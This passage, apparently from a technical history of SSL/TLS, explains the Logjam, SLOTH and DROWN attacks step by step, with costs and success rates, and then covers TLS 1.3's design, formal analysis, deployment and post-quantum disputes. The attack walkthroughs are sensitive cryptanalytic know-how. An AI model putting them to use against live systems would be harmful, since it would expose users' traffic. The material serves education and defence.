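As in FREAK, the server's signature does not indicate whether the server chose an export suite or an ordinary one. The ServerKeyExchange message also has the same format in both kinds of suite, so the browser expects the message it receives in step 3. Adrian and colleagues therefore call Logjam, unlike FREAK, a flaw in the protocol. The client and the server can both follow the standard and still fall victim to it.

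Browser makers could nevertheless have prevented the attack. The standard left it to the client to check that p was large enough, and browsers accepted 512 bits because refusing short primes would have cut users off from servers that offered nothing better. After Logjam, browser makers raised the minimum, and Chrome later dropped this form of Diffie-Hellman in favour of a version based on elliptic curves.

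#### One computation for each prime

Finding x from g^x mod p is called computing a discrete logarithm. The best known method, the number field sieve, does most of its work before the attacker needs to know g^x. The earlier toy exchange with p = 23 and g = 5, in which the server sends 8 and the client sends 19, shows why this is possible. The attacker first works out how to write a few small primes as powers of 5. With these, it takes only a little arithmetic to find either secret (all results are remainders on division by 23):

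```
Computed once:       2 = 5^2        3 = 5^16

Server sends 8:      8 = 2 × 2 × 2 = 5^(2+2+2) = 5^6           x = 6
Client sends 19:     19 × 5 = 95, which leaves 3 = 5^16
                     so 19 = 5^(16−1) = 5^15                   y = 15
```

The first line depends only on p and g, so the attacker can reuse it for any connection that uses the same values. The number field sieve is far more complicated, but it also builds a database of known logarithms for one prime and then expresses each new value in terms of them.

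The researchers did this for the two most common 512-bit primes. For each prime, they spent about three hours choosing polynomials and 15 hours collecting relations between numbers, using 2,000 to 3,000 processor cores. They then spent 120 hours solving a system of equations with 2.2 million rows, and the whole job took about a week. After that, a 36-core server could find the secret for a connection in about 70 seconds on average. By 2017, better software and hardware had cut the preparation to about two days.

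A FREAK attacker has to factor a different key for each server, which takes about four days on the same 36-core machine, but a Logjam attacker can prepare for one prime and then attack every server that uses it. This was especially useful because so many servers used the same primes. Of the popular websites that supported export Diffie-Hellman, 82% used a prime built into many versions of the Apache web server, and 10% used the default prime in an Apache module called mod_ssl. The remaining 8% used 463 different primes.

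The attacker still had to keep the browser waiting for about a minute. Some programs, such as the download tool curl, had long time limits or none. Firefox restarted its timer whenever it received a TLS warning, so an attacker could keep the connection open indefinitely by sending warnings. Some servers used the same x for many connections, so an attacker could find it once and reuse it. Microsoft's software kept each x for two hours.

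False Start, an optional shortcut, also helped the attacker. It lets a browser send its first request before receiving the server's Finished message. An attacker too slow to forge that message could still record the request and decrypt it later, including any cookie in it.

In March 2015, 8.4% of the HTTPS sites among the million most popular websites were open to the attack because they supported export Diffie-Hellman. The two completed precomputations were enough to attack more than 7% of those HTTPS sites.

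#### The cost of breaking 1024-bit primes

Most servers that supported Diffie-Hellman used 1024-bit primes, which people still considered secure. Adrian and colleagues estimated how much computation the precomputation for one of these primes would take. They started from a 768-bit calculation, which another team completed in 2016 using about 5,000 core-years (one core-year is one processor core running for a year). A formula for the running time of the number field sieve suggests that 1024 bits take about 1,220 times as long, or roughly six million core-years. After that, breaking each connection would take about 30 core-days, which an attacker could spread over many machines.

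Purpose-built chips would do this much more cheaply than ordinary computers. The researchers estimated that hardware able to prepare for one prime per year would cost about $13 million, with $8 million for collecting the relations and $5 million for solving the equations. In 2015 they had estimated hundreds of millions of dollars. Both figures are rough. The running-time formula can easily be wrong by a factor of ten, and the $5 million assumes that special chips would bring the same 80-fold saving that others had predicted for factoring. A large government could afford even the higher estimate. The US budget for code-breaking and related work was $10.5 billion in 2012.

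The benefit would have been large, because a few 1024-bit primes were even more widely shared than the 512-bit ones. The table gives the share of servers whose typical connections an attacker could have decrypted in early 2015:

| Servers | With one 1024-bit prime | With ten |
|---|---|---|
| Popular HTTPS sites, by eavesdropping alone | 17.9% | 24.0% |
| Popular HTTPS sites, if the attacker also alters the handshake | 37.1% | 56.1% |
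| Virtual private networks (IKEv1) | 66.1% | 66.1% |
| SSH, used to log in to remote computers | 25.7% | 25.7% |

The most useful prime for attacking websites differed from the one most common in VPNs and SSH, so an attacker would have needed two precomputations to target all three.

Documents leaked by Edward Snowden show that the NSA could decrypt traffic from many private networks just by eavesdropping. The agency's system needed recordings of both sides of the key exchange and any password the two ends had agreed in advance. An attacker who had broken a 1024-bit prime would need the same information. The researchers considered this consistent with such a break but acknowledged that the NSA might have used another method.

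Mathematicians had known for years that most of the work of breaking a Diffie-Hellman exchange depends only on the prime, and so can be done in advance. According to Adrian and colleagues, system builders mostly did not know this, while many cryptographers did not realise how few primes the internet relied on. Sharing a prime does no apparent harm if the prime is long enough. Adrian and colleagues recommended primes of at least 2,048 bits, or a move to elliptic curves, where this kind of precomputation does not apply.

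### SLOTH: MD5 signatures in TLS 1.2

TLS 1.2 allowed signatures based on MD5 alone, three years after researchers had demonstrated MD5 collisions. *Transcript Collision Attacks* (Bhargavan and Leurent, 2016) showed that an attacker could use such collisions to impersonate a client. Many engineers had thought that the fresh random values in each handshake would force an attacker to find a second input matching a given hash, which is still infeasible for MD5. In the attack, a victim logs in to a malicious website with a client certificate while the website connects to another server in the victim's name. The website puts carefully chosen data in parts of the messages that the recipients ignore, so that the two handshakes have the same MD5 hash and the victim's signature for one is valid for the other. Finding the collision took an hour on a 48-core computer. Attacking the combination of MD5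 and SHA-1 used in earlier TLS versions would have taken about 275 billion times as many hash computations. Impersonating a server was much harder and remained beyond academic resources, but about 31% of the most popular websites supported MD5 signatures. Bugs in some libraries, including Firefox's, made them accept these signatures even when configured not to. SLOTH stands for "security losses from obsolete and truncated transcript hashes", and The Register (2016) reported that the name was also a dig at the protocol designers' "laziness" in removing old cryptography.

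### DROWN: using SSL 2.0 to decrypt TLS

*DROWN* (Aviram, Schinzel and colleagues, 2016) showed that an attacker could use a server that still accepted SSL 2.0 connections to decrypt recorded TLS connections, including TLS 1.2, if those connections used RSA key exchange and the same RSA key. Many people had assumed that accepting SSL 2.0 was safe because, by 2016, almost no up-to-date program would open an SSL 2.0 connection. The victim did not have to use SSL 2.0, so Kocher's defence against forced downgrades, the pattern that newer clients put in the RSA padding, did not help.

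DROWN builds on Bleichenbacher's padding attack of 1998. The usual countermeasure, replacing a badly formatted secret with random bytes, works in TLS because the client must send a correct Finished message before the server sends anything encrypted with the new keys. In SSL 2.0, the server encrypts the client's challenge and sends it back as soon as it receives the client's encrypted master key.

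With an export cipher, only five bytes of the 16-byte master key are secret. The attacker can therefore test any encrypted block like this:

1. The attacker connects with SSL 2.0, chooses a 40-bit cipher and sends the block as the encrypted part of the master key, together with 11 unencrypted bytes.
2. The server decrypts the block and uses the result to encrypt the challenge. The attacker tries all 2^40 possible values of the five secret bytes until one of them decrypts the reply correctly.
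3. The attacker connects again and sends the same block.
4. If the five bytes found in step 2 also work for the new reply, the block has the right format, and the attacker knows its last five bytes. If they do not work, the server has made up different random bytes each time, so the format is wrong.

The standard countermeasure thus gave the attacker the information it was supposed to hide. A server was vulnerable even if it followed the SSL 2.0 specification and used the countermeasure correctly.

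#### From a TLS secret to an SSL 2.0 key

A block recorded from a TLS handshake contains a 48-byte premaster secret, but the SSL 2.0 server treats anything other than a five-byte key as badly formatted. The attacker, who can't read the block, uses multiplication to convert it into one that contains a five-byte key, as in Bleichenbacher's attack.

If the padded block, read as one large number, is divisible by 8, the attacker can multiply it by 7/8 and get another whole number of similar size. The result often still begins with the required bytes 00 02, but the other bytes are different. Occasionally one of them is a zero in the right place, and the server reads the last five bytes as a key. With 7/8, each recorded block has a 1 in 7,774 chance of success, so the attacker records many connections and tries several fractions on each. With ten fractions, about 1,000 connections are enough to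 find one that works.

After the first success, the attacker knows the last five bytes of the new block. Further multiplications move the known bytes to the front, which narrows the possible values of the whole number. The attacker then continues with a version of Bleichenbacher's method until only one value is left, and undoes the multiplications to recover the original premaster secret. This exposes only one recorded connection, but that connection may contain a password or a login cookie.

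For a 2,048-bit RSA key, the attack took about 40,000 connections to the SSL 2.0 server and 2^50 trial decryptions, which the researchers ran on graphics processors. A complete attack took less than eight hours and cost $440 on 200 rented Amazon machines, and took less than 18 hours on 40 graphics processors worth about $18,000.

#### A one-minute version

Bugs in OpenSSL made the attack much faster. OpenSSL servers let a client send unencrypted key bytes even with a strong cipher, and these displaced bytes of the encrypted key. By sending 15 known bytes for a 16-byte key, an attacker could leave one unknown byte and find it in at most 256 trials. The attacker then sent 14 known bytes to find the next, and so on. Finding all 16 bytes took an average of fewer than 2,000 trials, compared with up to 2^40 for each test in the general attack.

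With this bug, the researchers could decrypt a TLS secret in less than a minute on one computer, fast enough to attack a connection while the browser waited. The attacker could then impersonate the server and choose RSA key exchange, even if the real server preferred Diffie-Hellman. Forward secrecy, which protects recorded connections from DROWN, did not protect users from this live attack.

The bug had been in OpenSSL since at least 1998. Its developers fixed it by accident on 4 March 2015, while repairing something else. A year later, 26% of HTTPS servers were still vulnerable to the faster attack because they shared a key with a server running an older version of OpenSSL.

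### Why so many servers still accepted SSL 2.0

SSL 3.0 had replaced SSL 2.0 by 1996, but the IETF did not officially retire the old version until 2011, as CIO's *New TLS decryption attack affects one in three servers* notes. In early 2016, Aviram and colleagues scanned the whole internet and found the following:

| Servers | Accept SSL 2.0 | Exposed to DROWN |
|---|---|---|
| All HTTPS servers | 17% | 33% |
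| HTTPS servers with certificates that browsers trust | 10% | 22% |
| Most popular HTTPS websites | 13% | 25% |
| Mail servers on port 25 | 28% | 50% |

The figures in the second column are higher because organisations often use one RSA key for several servers. An operator could turn off SSL 2.0 on a website and still leave it open to attack through a mail server with the same key. TLS had no widely supported way to restrict a certificate to particular protocol versions, so the website could not prevent this.

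Mail server operators had a reason to keep SSL 2.0. When two mail servers cannot agree on encryption, they often send the message unencrypted, so even bad encryption seemed better than none. Aviram and colleagues describe this in their conference slides as the common view before DROWN. It was reasonable as long as a weak connection endangered only the message it carried, but nobody had considered that the same server could endanger any other site that shared its key, such as a bank's website.

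Some operators did not know that their servers still accepted SSL 2.0. In 2010, OpenSSL's developers tried to disable it by default by removing its cipher suites from the list that servers offered, but they left the protocol code active. Because of a bug, a client could still select a suite that was not on the list. The server would then complete the connection, even with an export cipher that its operator had explicitly disabled. OpenSSL fixed this in January 2016.

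The standards also contributed to DROWN. SSL 2.0 allowed the server to reply too early and included 40-bit export ciphers, and TLS 1.2 still required support for RSA key exchange with the padding format that Bleichenbacher had attacked. DROWN would have failed if the IETF had removed that key exchange, OpenSSL had actually disabled SSL 2.0, or operators had used separate keys for separate services.

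After the disclosure, OpenSSL's developers made it impossible to configure a TLS server that was vulnerable to DROWN. Microsoft had already disabled SSL 2.0 in all supported versions of its web server. Aviram and colleagues argued that vendors should remove obsolete cryptography before anyone finds a practical use for it. They accepted that vendors have good reasons to value compatibility and usually give it up only in response to a working attack. But there was no known working attack on TLS through SSL 2.0 until the researchers combined an 18-year-old attack, a 21-year-old protocol and keys that had been weak by design.

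## 2014 to 2026: TLS 1.3 and analysis before release

In April 2014 Eric Rescorla, co-author of TLS 1.1 and 1.2, posted the first draft of TLS 1.3. The IETF published the final version as RFC 8446 in August 2018, after 28 revisions. During those four years, researchers attacked the drafts and tried to prove them secure while the design could still change. TLS 1.3 is the closest thing to a test of whether engineers could have designed the protocol properly before releasing it. The test is imperfect because the designers of TLS 1.3 could learn from twenty years of attacks on earlier versions, which Hickman could not do when he designed SSL 2.0.

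### What the designers removed

Most of the features that attackers had used are missing from TLS 1.3:

| Removed | Attacks that had used it |
|---|---|
| Compression | CRIME (2012) |
| Renegotiation | Ray and Dispensa's attack (2009), Triple Handshake (2014) |
| CBC suites with MAC-then-encrypt | BEAST (2011), Lucky Thirteen (2013), POODLE (2014) |
| RC4 | Keystream biases (2013 and 2015) |
| RSA key exchange | Bleichenbacher's attack (1998), FREAK (2015), DROWN (2016) |
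| Diffie-Hellman primes of the server's choosing | Logjam (2015) |
| MD5 signatures | SLOTH (2016) |

RFC 8446 defines five cipher suites, down from 37 in the TLS 1.2 document, and all five use authenticated encryption.

TLS 1.3 also has a new handshake. The client guesses which Diffie-Hellman group the server will accept and puts its public value for that group in ClientHello. The server replies with its own public value. Both sides can then compute keys, so the server encrypts the rest of its messages, including its certificate. The server also signs a hash of the whole handshake up to that point. If an attacker swaps the cipher suites, as in FREAK and Logjam, the signature is invalid. Wagner had proposed a narrower version of this fix in 1996. The Diffie-Hellman groups now come from a fixed public list, as Wagner and Schneier had also recommended. The shortest prime on the list has 2,048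 bits.

A browser that supports TLS 1.3 must still connect to older servers, so attackers might try to force it down to TLS 1.2. To prevent this, a server that supports TLS 1.3 but receives a request for TLS 1.2 ends its random value with eight fixed bytes, which spell "DOWNGRD" followed by 01. A browser that offered TLS 1.3 and receives those bytes breaks off the connection. Kocher's padding pattern of 1996 worked similarly. In a TLS 1.2 handshake with Diffie-Hellman, the server signs its random value, so an attacker cannot remove the bytes. RSA key exchange has no such signature, so the protection is weaker.

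In September 2016 a representative of the US banking industry asked the IETF's TLS working group to keep RSA key exchange, because banks monitored their internal traffic by decrypting copies of it with the server's private key. Forward secrecy makes that impossible. Kenny Paterson replied that his view was "no", since the group was trying to build a more secure internet. The group left RSA key exchange out of TLS 1.3.

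### Proofs and models of the drafts

Hugo Krawczyk, whose 2001 proof had not covered padding, designed a handshake called OPTLS with Hoeteck Wee, and the working group based much of TLS 1.3 on it. Benjamin Dowling and colleagues published security proofs for two candidate handshakes in 2015 and for the tenth draft in 2016. Such proofs show that any efficient program able to break the protocol could be used to solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is hard.

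In 2015, Tibor Jager, Jörg Schwenk and Juraj Somorovsky pointed out that servers could still support RSA key exchange in older versions of TLS even though TLS 1.3 removed it. If a server uses the same RSA key for TLS 1.2 and TLS 1.3, and its TLS 1.2 code leaks whether padding is correct, an attacker can use the leak to forge a signature for a TLS 1.3 handshake. The attacker would have to finish before the client times out, which is difficult.

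On 21 February 2016, analysts and protocol engineers met in San Diego for the TRON (TLS 1.3, Ready or Not?) workshop. The team behind the verified library miTLS presented its work towards a provably secure implementation. Karthikeyan Bhargavan, Nadim Kobeissi and Bruno Blanchet presented an implementation from which a program could extract and check a model.

Symbolic models like theirs assume that nobody can learn anything from a ciphertext without the key, and they focus on how messages from different connections can be combined. A proof by hand usually covers one kind of handshake at a time, whereas a symbolic tool can search through full handshakes, resumptions and later messages together. Neither method covers programming errors, and a symbolic model would not have revealed Lucky Thirteen's timing leak or CRIME's changing record lengths.

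### An attack on a feature before its adoption

Cremers, Horvat and colleagues modelled the tenth draft of TLS 1.3 with Tamarin, a symbolic analysis tool. Tamarin's user describes what each party may do and states a property, for example that a server which accepts a client's certificate is really communicating with that client. Tamarin then works backwards from a violation of the property, searching for messages that could lead to it. If the search finishes, it produces either a proof that the property holds or an attack that violates it.

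The researchers proved the main properties of the draft. They then added delayed client authentication, a feature that the working group was considering for the next draft. It lets a server request a client certificate after the handshake and was meant to replace renegotiation.

Tamarin found an attack that combined the new feature with resumption. In the tenth draft, a client could resume a session by sending a ticket, which told the server which earlier secret to use. The attack involves a victim with a client certificate, a malicious website M that the victim visits, and a server S that accepts the same certificate:

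1. The victim connects to M, and M connects to S. The first connection leaves the victim and M with a shared secret K1. The second leaves M and S with a different secret, K2. S gives M a ticket for K2, and M gives the victim the same ticket as a label for K1.
2. The victim resumes its session with M by sending the ticket and a random value. M sends both to S, then passes S's random value back to the victim. M knows K1 and K2, so it can compute correct Finished messages for both connections.
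3. M asks S for a page that requires a certificate. S asks for the certificate, and M forwards the request to the victim.
4. The victim signs a hash of the handshake. M decrypts the signature, encrypts it again for S and sends it on. S now treats M as the victim.

The signature worked on both connections because the hash covered only values that M had made identical:

```
Before:  Sign( hash( client random, ticket, server random, certificate request, ... ))
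After:   Sign( hash( the same values, and the server's Finished message ))
```

The server's Finished message is a MAC whose key comes from K1 on one connection and from K2 on the other. Once the signed hash includes this message, S rejects the signature that the victim made for M. The working group confirmed the attack and made this change before it adopted the feature. Later drafts also require a client that sends a ticket to include a short MAC, called a binder, which proves that the client knows the secret associated with the ticket and ties that secret to the new handshake.

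The Triple Handshake attack had also worked by making two connections look alike. Everyone in the working group knew about it, yet their proposal allowed the same trick less than two years later. Knowledge of past attacks was evidently not enough to prevent the flaw, which the machine-assisted search found. Because no browser or server had shipped the flawed version, the repair took one change to a draft, whereas the renegotiation repair had taken years to reach most websites.

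The team later modelled draft 21, when most of the protocol had settled. They proved most of the properties they tested but found that a client cannot tell whether the server has accepted its delayed certificate. The two sides can therefore disagree about whether the client has logged in. RFC 8446 leaves applications to handle this.

### Disguising TLS 1.3 as TLS 1.2

The proofs did not help with old equipment. Many servers disconnected when they received TLS 1.3's version number, and retrying with an older version, which POODLE had exploited, was no longer acceptable. The working group therefore kept the old version field at the TLS 1.2 value and put the real list of versions in an extension, which old servers ignore. David Benjamin of Google also proposed that browsers regularly include meaningless reserved values in their lists of suites and extensions, so that a server that mishandles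 unknown values fails at once, while its programmers can still correct it.

Some middleboxes, the firewalls and proxies that inspect traffic between clients and servers, then failed to handle TLS 1.3. Google turned on a draft of the protocol in Chrome 56 in early 2017. Proxies made by Blue Coat mishandled it, and many school laptops in Montgomery County, Maryland, could no longer connect, so Google turned the draft off. Other middleboxes cut the connection when a handshake lacked some of the fields used in TLS 1.2.

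Engineers at browser companies spent much of 2017 testing variants on real connections. Draft 22, published that November, makes a TLS 1.3 handshake look like the resumption of a TLS 1.2 session:

- The client sends a random session identifier, although it has no such session to resume, and the server sends it back.
- The server's reply gives the version as TLS 1.2 and reveals the real one only in an extension.
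- Both sides may send ChangeCipherSpec, and the receiver throws it away.

In TLS 1.3, ChangeCipherSpec serves only to keep middleboxes from blocking the connection. Finding a way to make TLS 1.3 traffic look like TLS 1.2 delayed publication by about a year. Only trials on live networks could have shown that this was necessary. Without them, even a specification with no design flaws would have failed for some users at release.

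### Flaws found after publication

In 2019, Nir Drucker and Shay Gueron published Selfie, the first notable attack on the finished TLS 1.3. The protocol lets two machines authenticate each other with a secret that an administrator has installed on both, instead of with certificates. Suppose two backup servers, A and B, share such a secret, and each can act as client or server. A opens a connection to B, but an attacker sends A's messages back to A. The server program on A has the secret, so the handshake succeeds, and A treats the connection as one to B. If A sends a file over it for storage and then deletes its own copy, it may delete the only copy.

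The proofs were mathematically correct, but they did not cover this case because their model excluded machines that use one secret in both roles. Selfie does not affect ordinary websites, which use certificates. In 2022 the IETF published guidance on shared secrets and a method for tying each one to the identities of the two machines.

Other attacks affect TLS 1.3 connections through weaknesses outside the protocol. In 2018 Eyal Ronen and colleagues found that seven of nine TLS libraries still leaked the result of RSA padding checks through the processor's cache. An attacker running a program on the server's processor could use this leak to downgrade a browser from TLS 1.3 to TLS 1.2 with RSA key exchange, where no signature protects the "DOWNGRD" warning. ALPACA, from 2021, relies on certificates naming a site but not a service. An attacker redirects a browser's encrypted request to a mail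 or file server with a suitable certificate, and the reply may contain text that the browser runs as a script from the website.

The designers also knowingly accepted one weakness. A returning client can send its first request together with ClientHello, which saves a round trip, but an attacker can record that message and send it again. If the request is an order to pay $50, the server might pay twice. RFC 8446 warns about this and tells applications to use the feature only for requests that are safe to repeat.

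In the eight years since TLS 1.3 was published, nobody has found a flaw in it that lets an attacker on the network steal cookies from ordinary web traffic, as BEAST, CRIME and POODLE did. CRIME appeared only four years after TLS 1.2. This difference suggests that analysis before release helped, although researchers may also have moved to other targets. Removing so many features may also have helped, since a protocol with five cipher suites has fewer places for a flaw. The two effects can't be separated by comparing the versions' records.

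### Which versions are in use

In October 2018 the makers of the four main browsers announced that they would drop TLS 1.0 and 1.1 in 2020. Mozilla disabled both versions in March 2020 but restored them within weeks, because some government websites with information about COVID-19 still needed them. Mozilla disabled them again that summer. In March 2021 the IETF prohibited both in RFC 8996, which cites their dependence on SHA-1 and their lack of authenticated encryption.

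In May 2024, the SSL Pulse survey of popular websites found that about 28% still accepted TLS 1.0 and 30% accepted TLS 1.1. Almost all supported TLS 1.2, and 70% supported TLS 1.3. The share of connections that use TLS 1.3 is harder to establish. Cloudflare reported in October 2025 that more than half of the human traffic it handled used post-quantum key exchange, which requires TLS 1.3, so more than half of that traffic must have used TLS 1.3.

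TLS 1.2 is still permitted, and a carefully configured TLS 1.2 server with AES-GCM and elliptic-curve Diffie-Hellman avoids the attacks of 2009 to 2016. But the working group has stopped adding features to it and will make only urgent security repairs. The US standards agency, NIST (2026), announced on 19 November that its revised guidelines for government systems will change "should" to "may" for server support of TLS 1.2. The revised guidelines will not generally allow TLS 1.0 or 1.1, and NIST also plans to require authenticated encryption and to deprecate or disallow RSA key exchange.

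### The dispute over post-quantum key exchange

A large quantum computer could break both RSA and Diffie-Hellman, including the elliptic-curve kind. Nobody has built one large enough, but someone who records traffic today could decrypt it later. TLS 1.3 can therefore use ML-KEM, a method based on different mathematics, which NIST standardised in 2024. The client sends a public key, the server uses it to wrap a new secret, and the client unwraps the secret. Both sides then use this secret in place of the Diffie-Hellman secret when they calculate the session keys.

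Most software combines a secret from ML-KEM with one from the elliptic curve X25519, so an attacker has to break both. The dispute is over whether the IETF should also define a version that uses ML-KEM alone. The IETF slides *ML-KEM Post-Quantum Key Agreement for TLS 1.3* argue that this would be simpler, with no duplicate keys to manage, and would serve users who must follow the US National Security Agency's rules for sensitive systems. Opponents see little reason to give up a second layer of protection when ML-KEM is comparatively new. The best-known opponent is Daniel Bernstein, a co-author of the 2013 attack on RC4, who by August 2026 had written a series of nine blog posts about the dispute, up to *NSA and IETF, part 9* (2026).

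The working group now has a formal analysis triage team (FATT), a panel of specialists who advise on whether a proposed change to TLS 1.3 needs new proofs. It was meant to make the practice of the TRON years permanent. In this dispute, people disagreed about whether to use the team. Muhammad Usama Sardar, a researcher at TU Dresden, complained in June 2026 that someone who asked for a review had been made to justify the request, although it was the team's job to judge whether a review was needed.

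Kobeissi, who had presented at TRON ten years earlier, did an analysis himself. Sardar endorsed a summary of the results by another participant, John Mattsson:

- Key exchange with ML-KEM alone is secure in TLS 1.3 if ML-KEM is.
- The combined method stays secure unless both parts fail.
- Breaking the key exchange also breaks the authentication of the handshake.
- Reusing a key share destroys forward secrecy.

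Mattsson objected that the second result's apparent support for the combined method depends on the attacker. Against a quantum computer that can break the elliptic curve, the combined method is only as strong as ML-KEM alone. Sardar replied that people disagree about whether such a machine would break every elliptic-curve key. The proofs showed which assumptions each method relies on, but they could not show how likely ML-KEM is to fail.

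Andrew Lee, another participant, accused the chairs of declaring a consensus that did not exist and suggested, without offering evidence, that some supporters of ML-KEM alone were working for governments. The draft was still under revision in September. *ML-KEM Post-Quantum Key Agreement for TLS 1.3* (Connolly, 2026) marks all three sizes of standalone ML-KEM "N" in the column for recommended methods, which means that the IETF has not evaluated them and makes no statement about their suitability. The working group marks the combined method "Y".

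Sardar's own email shows that deployment was still incomplete. According to its headers, it left his university's internal mail server over TLS 1.2 and reached the IETF over TLS 1.3 with the elliptic curve P-256 and no post-quantum protection.

### Weaknesses found by AI

In July 2026, researchers at the AI company Anthropic reported two attacks they had found with the model Claude Mythos Preview. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes one that seriously weakens HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and another that works against AES with some of its rounds removed. TLS uses full AES and does not use HAWK, so neither attack affected it. The Cryptography Engineering blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains that the HAWK attack was easy to confirm, because anyone could run it against a weaker version of the scheme and recover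 keys within hours. The AES result was harder to check, because even when a computer can verify a formal proof, a human expert still has to make sure that the theorem states the right thing.

A more serious announcement followed on 2 December, when the National Security Agency told operators of national security systems to move to post-quantum cryptography immediately, citing discoveries by AI companies. Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement, published by Anthropic (2026), that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet. The companies wrote that the weaknesses lie in "the underlying mathematics", have always existed, pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies are withholding their methods. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI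 and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, reports that Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called the discovery new and valid, and said it concerned algorithms in current use.

The companies' joint statement does not mention TLS or name any algorithm. The weakness is in the mathematics, not in how TLS arranges its messages. But TLS relies on algorithms built on such mathematics, so the discovery could still expose its traffic.

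In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026), the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda infers from the agency's list of algorithms that organisations should look for in their systems that 256-bit elliptic curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". The list includes every elliptic curve for key exchange except the larger P-384 and P-521, but it does not include RSA. The 256-bit curves, P-256 and X25519, secure most TLS connections that lack post-quantum protection. Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, had received a briefing and told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves is affected (quoted in Tsai, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, 2026). Neither man gave technical details, so the public evidence supports a strong suspicion about the smaller curves and a weaker one about RSA.

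If Valsorda is right, the proofs of TLS 1.3 remain correct, but one of their assumptions is false for those curves. The proofs show that the handshake is secure if the Diffie-Hellman problem is hard, and no analysis of the drafts could have guaranteed that the problem was hard. An attacker could decrypt recorded connections despite forward secrecy, because the temporary keys would be breakable too.

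Clients and servers can make the repair without a new version of TLS by negotiating the combined method, which many already support. ML-KEM then protects the connection even if X25519 is broken. The National Security Agency had previously discouraged such combinations, and Valsorda takes its new willingness to accept them as a sign of urgency. Servers limited to TLS 1.2 cannot use the combined method, because the IETF defined post-quantum key exchange only for TLS 1.3.

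Certificates will take longer to replace than key exchange. The IETF's *Post-Quantum Authentication* describes the new key exchange as already being deployed and authentication as far behind. Two programs can protect a connection's secrecy as soon as both support the new key exchange, but a client remains open to forged certificates until it stops trusting every authority whose key an attacker could break. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027.

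## Why the protocol was repaired after release

Researchers had published warnings about most of the weaknesses in SSL and TLS long before anyone turned them into attacks. Several explanations might account for the late repairs. Cryptographers may have lacked the theory to design the protocol well or the tools to check it. Engineers may have ignored warnings until someone demonstrated an attack. Old browsers and servers may have kept weak features in use, or Netscape may have rushed. The dates of the warnings, attacks and fixes help test these explanations.

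### Eleven weaknesses and their dates

In the table below, the warning is the year someone first published the problem, even if only for another protocol. The attack is the year researchers first demonstrated or simulated a way to steal protected data or impersonate someone. The fix is the first standard that repaired the weakness, banned it or advised against it. A minus sign means the fix came before the attack.

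| Weakness | Warning | Attack | Fix | Years from warning to attack | Years from attack to fix | Removal from use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chained IVs | 1995 | 2011 | 2006 | 16 | −5 | Browsers dropped TLS 1.0 in 2020 |
| Signature omits the type of key exchange | 1996 | 2015 | 2018 | 19 | 3 | Browsers began refusing 512-bit primes in 2015 |
| Old RSA padding format | 1998 | 1998 | 1999 | 0 | 1 | TLS 1.2 still allows it |
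| Export-grade keys | 1999 | 2015 | 2006 | 16 | −9 | Over 25% of HTTPS servers accepted export RSA in 2015 |
| Biases in RC4 | 2001 | 2013 | 2015 | 12 | 2 | Under 10% of connections by 2018 |
| Distinguishable CBC padding errors | 2001 | 2003 | 2006 | 2 | 3 | OpenSSL patched them in 2003 |
| Compression before encryption | 2002 | 2012 | 2015 | 10 | 3 | Chrome turned it off in 2012 |
| Unchecked padding in SSL 3.0 | 2003 | 2014 | 1999 | 11 | −15 | Firefox disabled SSL 3.0 in 2014 |
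| MD5 signatures | 2005 | 2016 | 2018 | 11 | 2 | About 31% of popular sites accepted them in 2016 |
| Timing leak left by TLS 1.1 | 2006 | 2013 | 2014 | 7 | 1 | Over 10% of connections still used MAC-then-encrypt in 2018 |
| Renegotiation without a link between handshakes | 2009 | 2009 | 2010 | 0 | 1 | 82% of sites supported the fix by 2013 |

The median time from warning to attack was 11 years. The flaws in RSA padding and renegotiation first became public as attacks, so there was no earlier warning to act on. The time for chained IVs depends on which warning is counted, because Phillip Rogaway's 1995 warning was about IPsec. It was nine years from Bodo Moeller's 2002 message about TLS.

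In eight cases the IETF's fix came within three years after the attack. For chained IVs, export-grade keys and SSL 3.0's padding, the fix came 5 to 15 years before the attack. Those attacks worked anyway because browsers and servers still supported the older versions.

The table covers only weaknesses that someone eventually exploited, so it makes the early critics look more reliable than they were. An engineer in 2002 could not have known which warnings would matter. The attacks also did not necessarily cause the fixes that followed them. Work on TLS 1.3 began in April 2014, before Logjam and SLOTH, although van der Merwe reports that SLOTH was one reason the working group removed MD5 signatures from the drafts.

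### What theorists knew about combining encryption with a MAC

The designers of SSL 3.0 had little theory to help them decide whether to encrypt first or compute the MAC first. Krawczyk (2001), in *The Order of Encryption and Authentication for Protecting Communications*, noted that cryptographers had paid the question surprisingly little attention until about a year earlier. The three most popular protocols for secure connections had each chosen a different order (x is the message, E is encryption, and the plus sign joins two values):

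```
SSL and TLS    MAC-then-encrypt    send E(x + MAC(x))
IPsec          encrypt-then-MAC    send E(x) + MAC(E(x))
SSH            encrypt-and-MAC     send E(x) + MAC(x)
```

In 2000 Mihir Bellare and Chanathip Namprempre compared the three orders. Krawczyk and Ran Canetti then proved that encrypt-then-MAC gives a secure connection with any sound MAC and any encryption that withstands chosen-plaintext attacks. Krawczyk showed in 2001 that the other two orders have no such general guarantee.

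The paper proves this with an artificial cipher. The cipher first replaces every bit of the message with two bits: 0 becomes 00, and 1 becomes either 01 or 10. The pair 11 is invalid. The cipher then XORs the result with a random keystream, so someone who only listens learns nothing about the text. But an attacker who can alter the message can flip both bits of one pair and watch whether the receiver accepts it:

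```
                          Secret bit is 1    Secret bit is 0
Pair after encoding       01                 00
Keystream                 11                 01
Ciphertext                10                 01
Attacker flips both       01                 10
Receiver decrypts to      10, which means 1  11, which is invalid
Result                    accepted           rejected
```

The MAC does not prevent this, because the sender computed it on the original message. When the secret bit is 1, the receiver recovers exactly that message and finds the MAC correct. If a program sends the same password many times, the attacker can read it bit by bit. With encrypt-then-MAC, the receiver would reject both altered messages before decoding anything.

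Krawczyk also proved that MAC-then-encrypt is secure with two common kinds of encryption, stream ciphers and CBC. For CBC, the proof limits an attacker's chance of creating a false message that the receiver accepts:

```
chance ≤ Q² / 2^b  +  terms for the chance of forging the MAC

b = block length in bits
Q = number of blocks the attacker obtains or submits
```

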